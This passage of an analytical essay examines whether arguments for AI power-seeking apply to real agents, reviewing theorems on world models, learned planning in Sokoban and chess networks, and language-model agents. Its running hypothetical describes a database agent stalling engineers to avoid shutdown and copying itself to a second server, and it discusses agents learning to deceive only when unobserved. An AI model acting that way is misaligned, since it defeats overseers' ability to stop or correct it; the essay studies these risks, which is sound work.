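They find out what such an agent must know by making it choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose the vacuum robot's bedroom door sticks, and a push opens it 60% of the time. The robot has to push the door 25 times, returning to the hall after each attempt. Before it starts, it must either beep or flash its light. If it beeps, it succeeds only if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it flashes, only if the door opens more than $k$ times.

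By beeping or flashing, the robot in effect bets on how many times the door will open. The door opens more than 14 times with probability 0.586, so the robot should flash when $k = 14$. It opens at most 15 times with probability 0.575, so the robot should beep when $k = 15$. An observer who sees the robot switch at 15 can divide 15 by 25 to get 0.6, the door's actual probability of opening. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing the wrong signal in either case would reduce its chance of success by more than that failure rate allows. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch at 14, 15 or 16.

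The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating this for every state, action and possible next state. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with twenty-five attempts has depth 51. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 at that depth and at most 0.033 at depth 501. At depth 501, the error is at most 0.1 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best policy's chance of success ($\delta = 0.9$). So an agent that does badly at long tasks must still know its environment fairly well, if it keeps some minimum level of competence at all of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. A sufficiently general policy must contain information about its environment, even if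 the training method used no model.

They tried the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then tested them with a simpler set of bets. The recovered probabilities were off by 0.155 on average for agents trained on 500 steps, even with the deepest goals. The average error fell to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

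However, these agents were model-based. Each learned a model from its random steps and planned with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without a model develops one. Richens and colleagues offer only the theorem as their own evidence for that second claim.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The paper's second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not know the transition probabilities. Suppose the owner only ever asks the vacuum robot to be in a particular room at the next step, and the robot always picks the best door. An observer learns that no other door works better for that room. This would be true whether the chosen door worked 90% of the time and the others never did, or all the doors worked equally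 badly.

The robot's policy still contains some information about the flat. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single goal provides information about its environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. This holds for any reward function that isn't constant, with or without discounting. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits about an environment described by 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent with one goal can therefore act perfectly with very little knowledge of how its environment works.

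The result on short-sighted agents does little to weaken the argument that agents will seek power. Staying on is useful because of what an agent can do later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead seldom has a reason to resist shutdown. But the original arguments are mostly about agents with one long-term goal, such as winning chess games or making paperclips, and neither theorem covers them. A paperclip maker would probably have to achieve many different subgoals, such as buying steel and repairing machines. If it could handle a wide enough range of them, something like the main theorem might apply to it, but making a lot of paperclips doesn't guarantee that it can.

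### Older theorems that prove less

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) proves a weaker result: a regulator that minimizes the entropy of its environment (roughly, makes it as predictable as possible) must have a deterministic policy. Even this requires several strong assumptions. The theorem is supposed to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but this follows only if the policy itself counts as a model. Conant and Ashby interpret it as one because it assigns an action to each state, a standard by which a robot that takes the bedroom door in every state would have a model of the flat.

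Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this problem with tasks that are too easy. A policy that never varies can do well if only the next step matters, or if the same answer is nearly always right. Nayebi's theorems therefore require a mix of tests in which each of the two possible answers is often clearly correct.

Representation theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in the 1950s, assume that an agent is consistent, not that it is competent. Like the expected utility theorem in Omohundro's argument, they show only that a consistent agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, possibly under false beliefs. Richens and colleagues add that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random requires no knowledge of the world.

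The same series of bets can also recover an agent's model, including its false beliefs, if we instead assume that the agent's choices are good according to that model, whether or not they are good in reality. This version might be more useful to someone who wants to know what an agent believes about shutdown. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that competence requires one.

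### Randomness, hidden states and changed surroundings

The main theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the complete state of its environment. But the database agent sees only log messages and the output of its commands. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves versions of the theorem without either assumption.

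For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the vacuum robot could toss a coin to decide whether to beep or flash. It would then have at least half the best policy's chance on every bet, and the observer would learn nothing about the door. The guarantee is also a little weaker for these agents. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 501, the error is at most about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for an agent that doesn't act at random.

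More strangely, Cifuentes proves that an agent that is good at these goals must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. The agent only needs to know which bet to choose, because after its first action it can move at random until it has made all its attempts, without ever knowing where it is.

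Cifuentes suggests that the result could fail if successes counted for less the longer they took, and notes that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same to an agent with such goals, it would need no knowledge of the environment. The database agent observes nothing once it is off. Goals about its own observations might require it to know that shutdown ends those observations, but not whether a colleague or a duplicate finishes moving the records.

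Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that continues to perform well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended this result to sequences of decisions.

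An agent needs to know more to cope with changed surroundings than to pursue new goals in familiar ones. Suppose a status light on a server always goes out in the same step in which a process stops, and nothing the agent does can affect one without the other. The agent can pursue any goal on that server without knowing which event causes the other, but it needs to know this once somebody rewires the light. An agent could therefore be good at every task in one company's systems and still misunderstand an off switch that works differently from the ones there.

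### What competence implies about shutdown

Even if the database agent is competent enough for the main theorem to apply, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will foresee the effects of shutdown and act on them. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model in any specific way, such as for planning.

The information affects some of the agent's choices, since the observer recovers it from the agent's bets, but it might not affect anything else. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 25 bets on each of the 2,000 transitions make 50,000 bets, and a table could easily hold the right answer to each. If an agent had only this table and a fixed routine for moving between states, an observer could still extract an accurate model by asking it the right questions. But if one transition changed, the agent would have to relearn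 the affected answers one by one, much as the Q-learner had to learn through repeated shutdowns that the rules had changed.

The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no table could hold an answer for every goal up to a given depth. An agent that could handle them all would almost certainly have some general way of combining the facts it knows. This is a good but informal reason to expect broadly competent agents to satisfy the knowledge reading. The proof uses only the much smaller set of bets.

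An agent can also be competent without learning about unlikely events. Suppose an engineer shuts it down with probability $P = 0.01$ at any given step, and the agent is competent only up to depth 51. The bound on the error is then about 0.021, which is larger than $P$ itself, so the agent could act as if shutdown never happened. But the bound shrinks to zero as $P$ approaches 0 or 1, so it is tightest for events that are nearly certain. If this were the theorem's only limitation, a competent agent might not know how often engineers shut processes down, but it would have to know what happens once an engineer enters the command.

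But the theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which is false if one of the states is permanent shutdown. The proof depends on this assumption because each bet is about many attempts at the same transition, and an agent can be permanently shut down only once.

Suppose that standing aside leads to permanent shutdown with probability 0.9. An optimal agent has to stand aside 25 times and bet on whether this will cause at most $k$ shutdowns or more than $k$. When $k = 0$, it can win either bet only if it survives the first 24 attempts. A shutdown on the last attempt is then nine times as likely as another escape, so it bets on more than zero. When $k = 1$, it bets on at most one, because a second shutdown is impossible. Dividing the value of $k$ at which it switches, 1, by 25 gives an estimate of 0.04, but the true probability is 0.9.

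The agent in this example knows quite a lot about shutdown, including that it can happen only once, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent would know any of this. Competence at many goals is good evidence that the database agent can predict what happens when it restarts a connection or frees disk space, but weaker evidence that it can predict the results of a permanent shutdown.

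Engineers can satisfy the theorem's assumption during training by restarting the agent after every shutdown. The off state then leads back to the start of a job, and a sufficiently competent agent would have to know this. But a permanent shutdown after deployment doesn't lead back to a job, and an agent that expects to be restarted at the beginning of another job has less reason to avoid being switched off.

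### Extensions that allow permanent shutdown

Most of the published extensions don't solve this problem. Cifuentes assumes that every state can lead to every other, and so does Nayebi in the theorem for fully observed environments. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, but they prove a more modest result, that the agent must have an accurate model only of actions that reliably do what it intends, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. That result seems realistic, because the database agent could be excellent at moving records without knowing what happens when it runs commands it never needs.

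Nayebi drops the assumption in another set of theorems, for agents that can't observe everything. Given what has happened so far, the agent bets on whether a fixed sequence of actions will lead to a particular result. The actions are then carried out in the environment. Each bet is about a single run, so the theorems allow for permanent shutdown. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether the records will still be moving an hour after the engineer's message if it doesn't stall.

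Nayebi proves that an agent that does well on such bets on average must usually choose the right side when the result isn't close to a coin toss. These simple bets don't generally show how likely the agent thinks a result is. To find that out, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance to see where the agent switches.

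This avoids the problem with shutdown, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. The agent's goals are now to make good predictions, so an agent that achieves them can unsurprisingly predict. The result also covers shutdown only if some of the bets are about shutdown. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Because the condition is on average performance, the agent can also do badly on rare questions. If one bet in 1,000 is about shutdown, getting all of these bets wrong adds at most 0.001 to the agent's average shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

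In Yamin and colleagues' main theorem, which doesn't rely on bets about predictions, the agent has to act well in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose the database agent works for two companies and its only goal is to get the records moved. At one company, the engineers move the remaining records by hand after a shutdown, so stalling them only delays the work. At the other, nobody finishes the job. The engineer's message is the same at both, but the agent should allow the shutdown at the first company and stall at the second. If it does well enough at both, something in its memory must differ between the two by the time the message arrives. The theorem doesn't require that the agent can return from shutdown.

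How well the agent must do for the theorem to guarantee anything depends on how often the message comes. Suppose the right response is worth 10 points more than the wrong one at each company, and ignore discounting. If the message comes in every run and the agent's average score is within 1 point of the best possible, the contents of its memory at the two companies must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means any given contents are equally likely at both and 1 means the contents never overlap. If the message comes in only one run in 100, an agent that always responds wrongly loses only 0.1 points on average. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless the agent is within 0.05 points of the best possible score.

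Even an agent that meets this condition only has to tell the two companies apart. It might recognize each by name and have a different habit for each. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can recover predictions of each action's effects from the agent's memory, but only if the memory also contains enough information to evaluate a further set of goals that test those predictions.

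## Must a learned model be searched explicitly for the arguments to apply?

An agent may know how shutdown would affect its work but never compare the results of stalling an engineer who is about to shut it down with the results of not interfering. If the arguments for power-seeking require explicit search, they don't apply to such an agent. There is a good case for requiring search, because search can turn ordinary knowledge into plans that nobody taught the agent.

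### What search adds

Suppose the database agent has 20 commands, knows what each does, and looks for the sequence that will get the most records into the new database. An engineer is about to switch off its server. The only way to finish the job is to copy the migration program to a spare server, give the copy access to both databases, and start it. This takes three commands, so none of the 400 two-command sequences works, and only one of the 8,000 three-command sequences does.

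An agent that searches two commands ahead lets the migration stop, while one that searches three commands ahead takes over a second server. Both agents have the same goal and knowledge, and nobody rewarded either for surviving a shutdown. An agent that relied on a table of values could produce the same three commands only if it had already tried them in training and earned more reward as a result.

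This shows that search can be enough to produce a power-gaining plan if the agent also has a suitable goal and an accurate model, but other processes might produce one too.

### A strict definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a strict version of the requirement. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer.

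"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that search will matter most in unfamiliar situations. A mesa-optimizer works out its actions from its objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective when its surroundings change, even if its developers wanted something else. But the paper notes in a footnote that this assumes search is what gives a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Carlsmith was partly responding to the paper's definition of an optimizer when he dropped the explicit objective and required only something "close enough" to planning.

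The definition is also hard to apply. Taken literally, it might cover the vacuum robot with two numbers in its table, since the robot looks through its possible actions for the one with the highest number. Hubinger and colleagues probably don't intend this, because they suggest that a DQN agent, which also picks the action with the highest estimated value, could in principle learn to plan inside its network. They would have little reason to suggest this if DQN already counted. The shutdown question depends on whether the agent compares predicted outcomes, and the robot's table contains no predictions about owners or switches.

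### Planning without a built-in planner

Some networks learn to compare predicted outcomes even though nobody designed them to. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained DRC, the recurrent network with neither a model nor a planner built in, to play Sokoban from rewards alone. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the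 extra time.

A planner would show all these effects, but Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behavior and did not look for a plan inside the network. A large collection of rules of thumb might conceivably have produced the same results. Explicit search also solved more of the hardest levels, though it took longer. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours.

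Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. In some levels, the agent appeared to start with a direct route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

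To test whether these routes drove the agent's actions, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They changed the network's activity to represent the agent as never stepping on the short route and as starting on the long one. When they edited the network's final layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, they edited the route planned for a box, and the agent pushed it the long way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Editing the box's route in the first layer worked only 56.2% of the time.

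*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another DRC network makes such plans. The network contains grids of numbers, called channels, that correspond to the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. The network extends routes a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so an alternative can replace it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

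When the researchers erased what the network had stored in its 59 route channels, its success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

This network generates possible routes, predicts where they lead and chooses between them, so it satisfies the search reading even though its training was model-free. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer. One could dispute whether it explicitly represents an objective. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the numbers in the channels don't measure the length of a route. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose a longer one. But the agent can find a way around a wall whether or not it explicitly represents an objective,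 so it would be strange if the arguments for power-seeking depended on the answer.

Planning may be unusually easy to learn in Sokoban, because each move affects only nearby squares and DRC's internal grids match the layout of the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports modest planning in language models, in which internal features for an upcoming word influence whether the model writes "an" before it. Engineers therefore can't rule out search just by choosing a model-free training method.

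### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, normally combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the policy network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

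The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move. The square where the *third* move would land, such as the rook's square in the example, was unusually important. In one layer, the average effect of changing it was equivalent to reducing a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the square that differed between the positions, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a reduction from 50% to about 37%.

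They also cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million connections of this kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

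The network's choice therefore depends on what it represents as happening two moves later. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing different lines of play, and they did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies widely between positions.

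An agent that looks ahead along only one line would satisfy the knowledge reading. It can also accept a loss now for a later gain, as the knight sacrifice shows. With similar foresight about its off switch, it might interrupt its work to protect itself, even if it never compared that plan with any other.

### Copying a search into a network

Leela's network learned partly by imitating searches. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the method, which comes from AlphaZero. In each training game, a tree search picks the moves. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and a second output of the same network estimates who will win from each position the search reaches. The search keeps returning to moves that look good, and the engine plays the one with the most visits. Training then adjusts the policy network to make this quantity as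 small as possible:

$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{N}\,\log \pi(m).$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$, $N$ is the total number of visits, and $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the network gives to $m$.

Suppose a player can either sacrifice a knight or retreat it, and the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%. The search finds that the sacrifice leads to checkmate and spends 90 of its 100 visits there. The cross-entropy between the search's visit shares and the network's probabilities is then about 2.70. It would reach its minimum, about 0.33, if the network gave the sacrifice 90%, so training moves the network in that direction. After enough games, the network can recognize many such sacrifices without searching.

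This saves a great deal of computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero's search evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second. The policy network needs to process only the current position. The network cannot have memorized the answers, because chess has far too many positions, as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) notes.

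The network's choices remain sensitive to outcomes, although it runs no search when it makes them. If a black bishop guards the square where the rook would give checkmate, a search would reject the sacrifice, and a network that has learned from many similar searches will usually reject it too. But if a tournament decided to count stalemate as a win, a program that searches could use the new rule wherever its search reached the end of the game, while the network on its own would keep choosing moves suited to the old rule until someone retrained it.

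A company could do the same with the database agent by running a slow planner on thousands of simulated migrations and training a fast network to copy its choices. If the planner stalled engineers whenever a shutdown would leave records behind, the network would learn to stall them too. The search reading gives no reason to expect this if applied only to the finished network, and extending it to every system that owes its behavior to an earlier search would make it cover bottle caps. The knowledge reading handles the case better, at least if the network has learned to tell which shutdowns would leave records behind.

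### When caution overrides look-ahead

A network that has copied a search can still fail where the search would succeed. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final layer favored a different one. In 87.3% of these, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

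The researchers ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. The later layers seemed to override it because they favored safe play. When the researchers altered the network's activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Training would have taught the network to play the winning move if these positions had come up, because the search used in training spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on that move. They probably never came up, and the network applied a preference for safe play that helps in most games but was a mistake here. With enough search, the complete engine still found the winning moves.

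Something similar could happen with power-seeking. An agent might have learned to leave engineers alone because stalling them rarely helped it in training, and might keep doing so even when its own look-ahead favored stalling. If its developers then added an explicit search, the agent might start to stall engineers, although its goal and knowledge hadn't changed. Tests of the agent without search would not have revealed this risk. This extrapolates from chess, where the search has exact rules. A search over a poor model of the company's computer systems might not find anything useful.

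### Can overseers read the plan?

An explicit planner has a list of candidate plans, with a prediction and a score for each. Its developers can record the list and have a person or a program check it before the agent acts. Researchers had no such list for DRC, and although it only pushes boxes, more than five years passed between the first evidence that it planned and the first successful edits of its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues still could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. They also found that the probes in earlier studies had picked up activity that only correlated with the plan. Editing the agent's own planned movements through the channels they had identified changed its next step as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using a probe.

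Explicit search doesn't guarantee a readable plan, however, because the states MuZero searches through need not correspond to board positions. Even a correct reading of a plan may not reveal what the agent will do. Someone who found the winning move represented inside Leela's network and expected the network to play it would have been wrong in all 8,648 of those puzzles. Language models that reason in words are easier to read, but their words may not determine their actions either.

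### Plans that the agent never considers

An agent can also search without coming across a plan to gain power. In Carlsmith's electrical grid example, the AI schemes to supply only town A but never considers breaking into other computers to improve its calculations.

Engineers could easily keep a simple controller from considering ways to seize power. AlphaZero considers only legal chess moves, and a grid controller could likewise choose only from a fixed list of switch settings. The grid controller would never find a plan to break into a computer, however long it searched. But Carlsmith has in mind a system that can predict what it would achieve by seizing control, and he doubts that training could easily make such a system overlook that option.

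One possible counterexample, which Carlsmith credits to Ben Garfinkel, is that people rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because they have learned not to. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's goals, partly because most people object to murder in itself. He expects that people whose goals it did serve, such as sociopaths in a violent and lawless society, would consider it much more often. If so, the example gives little reason to think training could keep an agent from considering plans that would help it.

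Carlsmith also points out that the line between not considering a plan and having objectives that count against it is blurry. The difference may become clearer when the agent gets more computing time. If the grid controller has considered seizing control and rejected it because it objects to doing so, a longer search shouldn't change its decision, but if it has never considered the idea, a longer search might find it. Leela's policy network gave the winning moves a low probability, which steered the search away from them, so the engine found them only after more searching. A reluctance an agent learned in training might likewise only delay a plan to gain power.

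A fixed list of permitted actions doesn't weaken with more search, but it restricts only individual actions. The database agent took over a second server by copying a program, granting it access and starting it. Ordinary migrations may require all three commands, so engineers would have to forbid the combination, and they could do that only if they thought of it before the agent used it.

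## Which readings do today's language-model agents satisfy?

Today, the agent in the database example would most likely be a language-model agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. Such agents have much predictive knowledge, and they can search by writing out their options and comparing them. It is harder to say whether they pursue outcomes as the power-seeking arguments require, because most of their training taught them to continue human text and only a later stage rewarded them for completing tasks.

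### Learning to predict text

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It thereby learns the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions. For a text of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the product is

$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2).$$

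This formula treats actions and their results alike, and Zhu points out that a model can therefore learn both a policy and a world model from it. Suppose a training text is the log of an old migration, in which an administrator's commands alternate with the server's replies. The model has to predict the commands, as a policy would, and the replies that show what those commands led to, as a world model would. If a text mentions a result before the action that caused it, the model is also trained to infer the action from the result.

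Training texts also cover shutdown. Today's language models can easily answer the questions in Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, such as what would happen if they tried to stop people from turning them off. They can explain that a stopped process can't move records, and that if an agent resists, an engineer will probably revoke its access or cut the power.

But a model can give good answers of this kind and still predict the results of its own actions badly. Zhu cautions that pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods. Suppose restarting a server fails 1% of the time at night and 40% of the time at midday. Administrators do 95% of their restarts at night, and their logs don't record the hour. A model that has learned these logs perfectly will predict that about 3% of restarts fail. If an agent with this model restarts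 servers equally often at both times, about 20% of its restarts will fail. Predictions about resisting shutdown could go wrong in a similar way, since many written accounts of machines that refuse to be switched off are science fiction.

The knowledge reading also requires that predictive knowledge guide the agent's choices, and pretraining ensures this only indirectly. When a table is locked, a pretrained model types a different command because the administrators in its training texts did so. If those administrators often skipped the backup, the model may skip it too, even though it could predict, if asked, that this risks losing the records.

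Developers can strengthen the connection by training a model on records of actions and their results. Some use these records to build a separate simulator, while others train the policy itself to predict what its actions will do. Zhu's example of the second approach is Fast-WAM, a robotics system that learned to predict future video frames along with its actions. When it acts, it can skip the video predictions and still perform about as well as systems that make them. Zhu suggests that learning to predict may have given it useful representations. If so, predictive knowledge would be guiding its choices without search.

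### Rewarding success

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good responses and on people's ratings of its answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The program might check whether software passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

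In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that in this kind of training, developers let a model try anything and reinforce whatever leads to the right answer. He said the model learns to notice when it is on the wrong track, change course, and try one strategy after another.

This stage is model-free in the textbook sense if the training method includes no component for predicting what happens next. But the network it adjusts already contains a lot of information about what leads to what. The Q-learner had to disable its off switch by chance several times before it assigned that action the highest value. A language model can read in a manual that a certain command disables the switch. If training has taught it to use whatever information it has to finish the task, it could disable the switch on its first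 attempt, as the planner did.

The textbook distinction between model-based and model-free agents is therefore a poor guide to these agents. Reinforcement learning trains them toward certain outcomes, and pretraining gives them the knowledge to predict which actions will produce those outcomes.

### Searching in words

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the database agent is told that it will be shut down in ten minutes, it might write that carrying on as before would leave half the records stranded, and that it could instead finish the current table and leave a note for whoever takes over, or ask for another hour. If it predicts the result of each option and chooses by comparing those results, it satisfies the search reading, even though nobody built a search algorithm into it.

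Agents can carry out very large searches this way. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and reviewed one another's work. Across the two sessions, Claude produced 31 million tokens of output.

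Claude could safely try 650 bad ideas because a failed calculation does no damage. The database agent can't safely find out what deleting a table does by deleting it, so it has to predict the result. Some agents that operate websites use a language model to make such predictions. Zhu lists several, including WebDreamer and WebWorld, that treat the world model as a separate simulator and use its predictions to plan. Such an agent is model-based even by the most literal criterion, since it consults a separate predictive component before it acts.

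When an agent only writes out its reasoning, it is less clear that the written comparison determines its choice. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards usually scores only the result, so an agent can earn full reward for a good action that it justified with a bad argument.

Whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its decision probably depends on how hard the task is. If a model can solve a problem only after writing several pages about it, the writing must help it reach the solution. But a model can decide whether to reply "understood" to an engineer without writing anything first, and any reasons it gives could be an afterthought. Shutdown decisions are often this easy, so an agent's written searches in mathematics don't show that it reaches those decisions by searching.

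One could test whether the agent's written reasoning influences its choice by editing that reasoning, much as Bush and colleagues edited the routes inside the Sokoban network. Suppose the agent has written that nobody will finish the migration if it stops. A researcher changes this to say that a colleague will finish it in the morning, then lets the agent continue. If the agent had planned to stall but now agrees to stop, the prediction was influencing its choice. If it stalls anyway, the prediction was probably not the reason.

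### Consequences or imitation

So far, these agents look like good candidates for both the search and knowledge readings. But Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that they differ in an important way from the agents that the classic arguments were about. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He points out that an AI choosing its actions at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new branch of science, so if an AI does something that impressive, there must be an explanation of how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

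One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has what amount to desires about the future and finds actions that fulfill them. He counts both reinforcement learning and model-based planning as consequentialism. The other is imitative learning, in which the system predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitative learning.

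Both model-based and model-free systems can be consequentialist in his sense. AlphaZero searches with a perfect model and the Q-learner has no model, but both choose actions that lead to reward. A language model that has only been pretrained is not consequentialist in this sense, although it can predict far more about engineers and off switches than either of them. Yudkowsky uses the word more narrowly and would call the Q-learner a pseudoconsequentialist, because it makes no explicit forecasts.

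Byrnes groups planning with trial and error because he expects both to turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. If developers penalize an AI whenever they catch it lying, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". A planner can predict that undetected lies go unpunished, and a model-free learner can discover this from its rewards. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy similarly found the policy that behaves honestly in the supervisor's simulation and cheats in reality. Elsewhere, Byrnes describes ruthless consequentialist AI as the kind to which instrumental convergence fully applies.

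Byrnes means imitation in a very strict sense. A person who wants to copy someone's accent has to work out which mouth movements will produce the sounds they heard. A language model has no such step, because its prediction of the next word is also the word it writes. He argues that people and animals cannot learn this way, and that an AI that does will not be ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates are not ruthless.

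This challenges the optimization reading in particular. Suppose two agents have each completed several hundred migrations. One predicts what a good administrator would do next, and the other learned by trial and error whatever got the records moved. If an engineer announces a shutdown, a good administrator would normally save the work, write a note and stop, so we would expect the first agent to do the same. The second agent's past migrations give us no such reason to expect it to stop, unless its training also rewarded stopping. Yet the optimization reading treats the two agents as equally worrying, because they bring about the same outcome equally reliably.

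Byrnes expects more capable AI to be ruthless, whether or not it is a language model. If language models go on relying on imitation, he expects that they will never get far beyond what humans have already written, and that developers will eventually switch to another kind of AI that can. If developers find a way to take language models that far, he thinks they can do it only by making the models much more consequentialist.

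### Would an imitator seek power?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitators against the more extreme charge that they might wipe out humanity. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, which an advanced imitator is unlikely to produce.

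They then rebut six opposing arguments. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting people accurately is hard, so the system has to decide what to attend to and think about. Some part of it might come to make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. That part could then realize that it would predict better if it controlled humanity and put all available resources into prediction.

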